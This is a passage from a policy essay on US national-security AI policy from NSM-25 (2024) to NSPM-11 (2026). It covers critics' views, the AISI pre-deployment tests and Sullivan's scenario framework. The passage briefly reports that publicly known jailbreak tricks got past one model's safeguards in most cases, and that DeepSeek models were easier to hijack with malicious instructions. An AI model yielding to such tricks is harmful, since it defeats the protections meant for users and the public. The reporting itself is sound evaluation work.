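Policy analysts mostly approved of the memorandum. CSIS called NSM-25 a "landmark" document, as did Rep. Don Beyer, a Democrat on the House AI task force, in his office's *Beyer Statement on President Biden's National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Paul Scharre of CNAS valued its acknowledgment that AI could cause unintended harm, because much of the text was about the danger of falling behind. Owen Daniels of CSET thought it strengthened a signal to allies and rivals that Washington meant to develop military AI responsibly, but he was less sure that rivals would believe it or do the same.

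The legal and policy journal Just Security (2024) collected more mixed reactions. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist and former White House official, thought the protections went well beyond what was required. He also liked that the detailed rules were in a separate Framework, which officials could amend more easily than a presidential memorandum. But his answer to whether NSM-25 would meaningfully restrict agencies was "kind of, maybe", because it contained so many exceptions.

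In July 2024, three months before the speech, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Brennan Center and ten other organisations wrote to Sullivan and to Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff. In the letter, published by the Brennan Center (2024), they asked for public disclosure of which systems the memorandum covered, regular reports to Congress, narrow and temporary waivers, and oversight from outside the agencies. They also called for bans or heavy restrictions on uses of AI such as mass surveillance, predictive policing and choosing military targets.

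The groups got time limits on waivers, a qualified ban on emotion recognition, and safeguards much like those for civilian agencies, but not outside oversight. Patrick Toomey of the ACLU wrote in the Just Security collection that agencies would go on "policing themselves". Miller (2024) reported the same complaint from the Center for Democracy and Technology in *Biden administration's government guardrails for AI face criticism from advocacy groups*.

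Toomey also objected to the word "solely" in the ban on targeting people for exercising their rights. He said the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security had long got around such limits by citing some additional reason, however vague. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center argued that the public would not know which programmes came under the Framework and which under the OMB rules. She doubted that agencies' own privacy offices could make up for this, because those at Homeland Security had failed to stop religious profiling and the surveillance of Americans for their political beliefs.

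Two former NSC officials discussed the waivers. Ashley Deeks, a law professor, wanted a strict standard for granting them and an NSC-led review of high-impact uses. She noted that NSM-25 required no reports to Congress. Brianna Rosen thought it was a problem that intelligence agencies would run the waiver process themselves without a mandatory outside board.

Both wrote as if the Framework had not yet been published, although the White House had released it with NSM-25. Its limits on waivers address part of their criticism. Privacy officers also had to describe and justify every waiver in their regular reports under a 2007 law. Those reports go to Congress and to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes. But Patel warned that such reports had often been "sanitized", and they would arrive only after a waiver had taken effect.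 The central objection still holds, because nobody outside the agency had to approve a waiver or a high-impact use beforehand.

The accreditation and legal reviews that officials described on the press call are internal checks too. Neither the officials nor Sullivan, in his prepared remarks, addressed oversight from outside the executive branch.

### Burden, money and influence abroad

Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, by contrast warned Washington in the Just Security collection against restricting its own agencies and companies too much, because China would not respect American limits. He wanted officials to keep reviewing the lists of prohibited and high-impact uses. R Street's *Cybersecurity Implications of the First-Ever U.S. National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) was more favourable, finding that the White House had tried to avoid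 overregulation and delay.

Sullivan responded to this worry by saying that safeguards would speed up the work, and he promised to update the Framework regularly. Pugh's concern about the workload was reasonable, since each high-impact use came with a dozen minimum safeguards. But an agency in a hurry could ask its own chief AI officer for a waiver, so Toomey's fear that the limits were too weak is more convincing than Pugh's fear that they were too strict.

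Shea-Blymyer counted eight tasks due within a year for which AISI was fully or partly responsible, and said it lacked the money and staff for them. It would need highly skilled technical people to test models and experienced administrators to work with other agencies. Sullivan said he wanted Congress to fund the memorandum's requirements and had received "strong bipartisan signals of support", but he could not promise the money.

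Other critics focused on international relations. Bill Drexel of CNAS complained that the United States talked a great deal about norms and risks while China offered developing countries skills and infrastructure. Sullivan's preview of the AI diffusion policy partly addressed this complaint. Thompson Chengeta, a professor of international law, wanted binding treaties on military AI, which NSM-25 did not propose. Rosen thought Sullivan's closing promise to "win the competition for the 21st century" would make agreement with China harder.

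### Deadlines after Biden's term

Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS pointed out that every deadline after 20 January 2025 would depend on the next administration. Even with its support, he expected agencies to resist change unless the president's team pushed them for years. CSIS thought Kamala Harris would probably continue most of Biden's AI policy. It suggested that Trump might cancel only parts of NSM-25, since he too wanted far more electricity to compete with China in AI.

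The public text of NSM-25 contains 30 tasks with a time limit that runs from 24 October 2024.

| Time limit | Due date | Tasks | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 23 November 2024 | 1 | Working group on buying AI |
| 45 days | 8 December 2024 | 1 | Coordination group of chief AI officers |
| 90 days | 22 January 2025 | 3 | Meeting on visas; review of intelligence priorities |
| 120 to 150 days | 21 February to 23 March 2025 | 6 | Ability to run classified cyber tests; strategy on international rules |
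| 180 days | 22 April 2025 | 10 | AISI's testing of two models; its guidance for developers |
| 210 to 270 days | 22 May to 21 July 2025 | 7 | Advice on purchasing rules; AISI's report to the president |
| 365 and 540 days | 24 October 2025 and 17 April 2026 | 2 | Report on consolidating AI systems; guidance on computer-based biological and chemical research |

Only two of the 30 tasks were due before Biden left office, and each required setting up a group of officials. The Framework separately required agencies to appoint chief AI officers and create AI boards by 23 December 2024, but they had until 22 April 2025 to start applying the safeguards for high-impact uses. Officials were free to act sooner, but they could meet every deadline in Biden's term without testing any models or applying those safeguards.

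## What happened to the policy from November 2024 to December 2026

### Biden's last three months

AISI and its British counterpart published the results of two joint pre-deployment tests before Biden left office. On 19 November 2024 they reported on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They had tested its skills in biology, cyberattacks and software development, and how well its safeguards blocked harmful requests. The model solved 32.5 percent of the 40 public hacking challenges AISI gave it, while the best comparison model solved 35 percent. Publicly known tricks got past its safeguards in most cases. On 18 December the institutes reported on OpenAI's o1, which solved 45 percent of the 40 challenges, including three in cryptography that no other model AISI tried had solved.

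The gap between 45 and 35 percent is only four challenges, and the institutes warned that their results were preliminary and did not show whether a model was safe. NSM-25 had asked AISI to try to test two models by April 2025, and AISI nominally met that target four months early. But the test of Anthropic's model came out of the August agreements with the companies and would have happened without the memorandum. Anthropic released that model on 22 October, two days before Biden signed the memorandum.

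Talks with China also led Biden and Xi to agree in November 2024 that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, as Sullivan (2026) recalled in *The Tech High Ground*. The Framework had already imposed a similar rule on American agencies.

The AI diffusion policy that Sullivan had previewed came out on 13 January 2025, a week before the end of Biden's term. The Commerce Department sorted countries into three groups. Buyers in 18 close allies could get advanced chips fairly freely, while China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes remained barred from buying them. All other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland, faced limits on how much computing power they could import, though data-centre operators that met security standards could import more. The department also required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed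 models.

### New president, old memorandum

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, but not NSM-25. In the same document he told his National Security Advisor to review every national security memorandum of Biden's term and recommend within 45 days which to rescind. NSM-25 stayed formally in force for another 16 months. By then all 30 of its deadlines had passed, 28 of them under Trump, but officials had little reason to hurry with tasks from a memorandum he had put under review.

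On 13 May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the diffusion rule and told its staff not to enforce it. Companies would have had to comply with most of the rule two days later. The department argued that the rule would have stifled innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Geoffrey Gertz of CNAS had raised much the same worry about American chip limits in October 2024. Trump kept the aim of getting other countries to use American AI, and in July 2025 he ordered a programme to promote exports of complete packages of chips, models and services.

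On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed AISI the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. But CAISI remained the companies' main government contact for voluntary testing, and it still looked for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. Lutnick also gave CAISI the jobs of assessing rivals' AI systems and resisting foreign rules he considered burdensome for American companies. That autumn CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models, finding that they performed worse than American ones and were much easier to hijack with malicious instructions.

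### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon did the most to shape the 2026 memorandum. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using the model for lethal autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and turned to other suppliers, and a legal battle followed. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, a pair of assessments from the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen and Horowitz both connect the memorandum's contract rules to this dispute.

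In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, the White House fact sheet for the new memorandum.

### What NSPM-11 changed

Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026. It has 11 tasks with deadlines, four due by 3 September and seven by 3 October.

| Subject | NSM-25 (2024) | NSPM-11 (2026) |
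|---|---|---|
| Buying AI | Working group sends advice on purchasing rules within 210 days | Agencies review and update their own purchasing within 120 days |
| Testing | AISI seeks voluntary tests of new models for dangers to the public | Defence and intelligence officials write standard tests for AI in national security |
| Rights | Framework of banned uses and minimum safeguards | Short list of prohibitions; new governance policy within 90 days |
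| Suppliers | Make it easier for newcomers to compete | Use several suppliers; none may be able to switch off a system |
| Theft of models | Review of intelligence priorities; guidance on weaknesses | Security partnerships with willing companies within 120 days |
| International work | Strategy on international rules, including engagement with competitors | Strategy to share findings on foreign AI with allies |

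Trump went further than Biden in pushing the AI adoption that Sullivan had called for. Biden had asked for advice on purchasing rules, but Trump told the agencies to change their own procedures. He also told them to close the gap between the AI available to the public and the AI available to national security staff. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI*, highlighted the instruction to the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to build "deep, proactive" relationships with frontier AI companies.

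Both the purpose of the testing and the responsibility for it changed. The White House addressed NSPM-11 to 15 officials, but not to the Secretary of Commerce, and the memorandum gives no task to CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department. AISI's tests under NSM-25 were meant to show whether a model that anyone could buy might help someone build a weapon. The new tests are meant to show whether the government's own systems are secure and do what their users need. Trump dealt with the most advanced models separately in an executive order of 2 June, which set up a voluntary regime for them and proposed an AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026).

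NSPM-11 was more specific than Biden's NSM-25 about protecting models from theft. The government's partnerships with companies could include sharing threat intelligence, helping to vet staff, joint exercises in attacking AI systems, and better security at data centres. They would also cover "malicious distillation", in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of a better one. NSPM-11 comes closer than NSM-25 to the timely warnings Sullivan had promised developers, although it lists them only as something a partnership may include.

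### Control over suppliers

The biggest addition is a rule that no company or adversary may be able to stop, degrade or significantly alter an AI system that US forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies are to enforce this through contracts or other means. The rule affects even companies with no objections to military work, because many customers reach a model through its developer's servers, where the developer can update it or cut off access at any time. A company selling to the Pentagon would have to give up that power, perhaps by installing a copy of the model on government computers, and get approval before replacing it with a new version.

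Trump backed the rule with a penalty. Agency heads must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policies. This applies even when the company is only a subcontractor. An agency that still needs the company can grant an exception for up to a year, and its head must personally report the exception to the White House within 30 days. These exceptions let an agency keep a supplier, unlike the waivers in NSM-25, which let an agency skip a safeguard on its own use of AI.

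Crowell & Moring thought the penalty was aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, but the text doesn't mention usage limits or define a pattern of conduct. The firm also wondered whether companies might come to feel that lending staff to a planned reserve of AI experts from outside government was part of doing business with the Pentagon.

Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, thought the dispute with Anthropic raised two questions: who controls a system once the military is using it, and what the military may lawfully do with it. NSPM-11 settles the first in the government's favour. On the second, it forbids unlawful surveillance and leaves the weapons rules for later, but it does not settle who decides what is lawful if a company and the Pentagon disagree. Nguyen wanted Congress to set the limits. I agree,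 because a ban on "unlawful" surveillance adds nothing to the law, and Anthropic objected to uses that the Pentagon might consider legal.

### The loss of the Framework

Section 3(f) rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which must chiefly mean the Framework. In its fact sheet, the White House called NSM-25 outdated and said it burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and made them dependent on single suppliers, but gave no examples. The complaint about burdens has some merit, given the dozen minimum safeguards for each high-impact use. The complaint about suppliers is odd, because Biden had ordered officials to find ways to let more companies compete. Agencies may well have become too dependent on one company by 2026, but NSM-25 did not require this.

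The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objected most strongly to the loss of the Framework. EPIC argued in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 gives "lip service" to constitutional rights without telling agencies how to protect them. For the software described earlier that flags travellers as possible terrorists, NSPM-11 still requires testing and makes the agency's head accountable, but it no longer requires the yearly inventory or the comparison between demographic groups.

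Some of this could return, because Trump told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and a committee on national security systems to write a new governance policy by 3 September 2026. The policy is to follow, where appropriate, the OMB's 2025 rules for civilian agencies, which require testing, impact assessments and human oversight for high-impact uses. But the old guidance lapsed immediately, so for up to 90 days agencies had no government-wide replacement for the Framework.

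EPIC also objected that NSPM-11 refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", although the Constitution and many privacy laws also protect noncitizens in the country. The memorandum can't take those rights away, and it separately requires agencies to respect the Constitution. But an official could still read the wording as permission to take less care with permanent residents' rights.

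### Continuity or a break

Michael Horowitz, who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon under Biden, saw "more continuity than change" in NSPM-11. He pointed out that experts from both parties had long wanted commanders to be responsible for how their forces use AI. Nguyen thought the memorandum treated speed and safeguards as joint requirements, which is close to Sullivan's 2024 argument. Rocco also welcomed it in an advocacy group's statement, *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*. By contrast, Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting speed first.

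Horowitz is more convincing on adoption than on rights, since faster adoption was also the main subject of Sullivan's speech. On rights, Biden's administration listed specific things officials could not do with AI, while Trump's relies mostly on existing law and the judgment of the people in charge. Horowitz himself doubted that this approach would work under a White House that, in his view, recognised no limits on executive power. He also asked how the country would benefit from depriving itself of one of the world's leading AI companies.

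### The autonomous weapons directive and the other deadlines

NSPM-11 also ordered a new version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, by 3 September and a review every year. The existing version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that people can exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force and sets guidelines to make failures rarer and less harmful, but it does not ban such weapons. Horowitz said that officials already expected an update and that a clearer text could help, given how closely the public now read it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued that the definitions needed updating because people could not agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon.

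A Senate panel also approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons that summer, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

It is unclear whether the administration met its September and October deadlines. A lack of public documents would not prove that it missed them, because one of the September documents is a classified annex and White House officials must review two of the October documents before publication.

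### Sullivan's eight worlds

Sullivan, by then a professor at Harvard, spent much of 2026 developing the ideas in his speech. In January he published an opinion piece, *AI risks* (2026), calling for closer cooperation with China against military escalation, terrorist misuse and economic shocks. The same month he published an article in *Foreign Affairs* with Tal Feldman, a law student who had built AI systems for the government. It is available as Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

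Sullivan and Feldman turned the speech's point about uncertainty into three questions. Will AI advance to superintelligence, meaning systems that far outpace humans and can improve themselves, or will it level off with uneven abilities? Is it easy or hard to catch up with a breakthrough? Is China racing to build the best models, or concentrating on using and copying them? With two possible answers to each question, there are eight possible worlds.

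| World | AI progress | Catching up | China racing? | Main advice to Washington |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Yes | Consider a national crash programme; tighten chip controls; seek restraint with China |
| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | No | Protect the lead and slow down where safety requires it |
| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Yes | Keep up, but build defences against widely available AI |
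| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | No | Use a short lead to strengthen defences; spread American systems |
| 5 | Levels off | Hard | Yes | Fund long-term research; adopt AI quickly at home and in the military |
| 6 | Levels off | Hard | No | Concentrate on safety and on sharing the benefits |
| 7 | Levels off | Easy | Yes | Spread American systems abroad, perhaps with open models |
| 8 | Levels off | Easy | No | Make American and allied systems the world's default |

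Officials should choose the world they think most likely, test each policy against it, and then check how badly the policy would fail in the others. They should also prepare a plan for each world, and intelligence agencies should watch for signs of which one is developing.

The framework suggests that Sullivan's 2024 argument depended on how AI develops. His warning that the country with the best AI could still lose by failing to use it fits scenarios in which AI progress levels off, because rivals then have time to win by using AI better. If superintelligence arrives and is hard to copy, even a narrow lead at the frontier could be decisive, and slow adoption by a supply office would matter less.

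But officials can't use it to decide what to do without probabilities, and Sullivan and Feldman gave none. The answers to the three questions also affect one another. Sullivan and Feldman expected China to start racing "overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence, which would turn World 2 into World 1 just when the American lead became most valuable.

### No finish line

In *The Tech High Ground*, in the May/June 2026 issue of *Foreign Affairs*, Sullivan called the idea of a race to a finish line "misleading and counterproductive". He argued that the contest with China had no end date and that being first to a discovery was no longer enough if others deployed it faster. He wanted the United States to build lasting strengths in four areas: industry, military innovation, the world's digital infrastructure, and stable relations with China.

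Sullivan defended chip export controls more firmly than he had in January. He wrote that relaxing them meant "voluntarily surrendering" one of America's most decisive advantages. A few months earlier, Trump had said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. But Sullivan and Feldman had argued that the value of the controls depends on how China catches up. In their view, the controls do little if China has good chips of its own, and only buy time if China mainly copies American models.

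Sullivan also repeated his line that "uncertainty breeds caution" and called for standard tests of AI systems before release. On military AI, he thought the debate over surveillance and autonomous weapons had shown that norms lagged behind the technology, and he wanted rules grounded in law and values. He was more candid about the drawbacks than in 2024, conceding that such rules would make it harder to compete in military innovation because rivals probably wouldn't follow them. This is difficult to reconcile with his claim that safeguards let a country move faster. Both can be true if testing speeds up adoption while bans on particular uses slow it down, but Sullivan didn't make that distinction.

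On 5 October 2026, Sullivan told a Harvard audience that the American lead in frontier AI was about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). He attributed the lead mainly to chips. He said China made only about 4 percent as many chips as Nvidia, but that smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres raised its effective share to nearly 40 percent. Bajraktari, who runs a think tank on technological competition, called the race increasingly "neck and neck".

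If the estimate of a six-month lead is right, the case for fast adoption is stronger than it was in 2024, when Paul Scharre of CNAS considered a lead of 18 to 24 months. American forces would now be using older AI than China's forces if they took seven months longer than China's to adopt it. At Harvard, Sullivan put more weight on the danger that each country would be so intent on winning that neither would take the necessary steps on safety. He said that "avoiding a race to the bottom" of this kind was perhaps the most important race. He did not think China was ready for an agreement to slow frontier AI development, but he expected the two governments would eventually have to negotiate.
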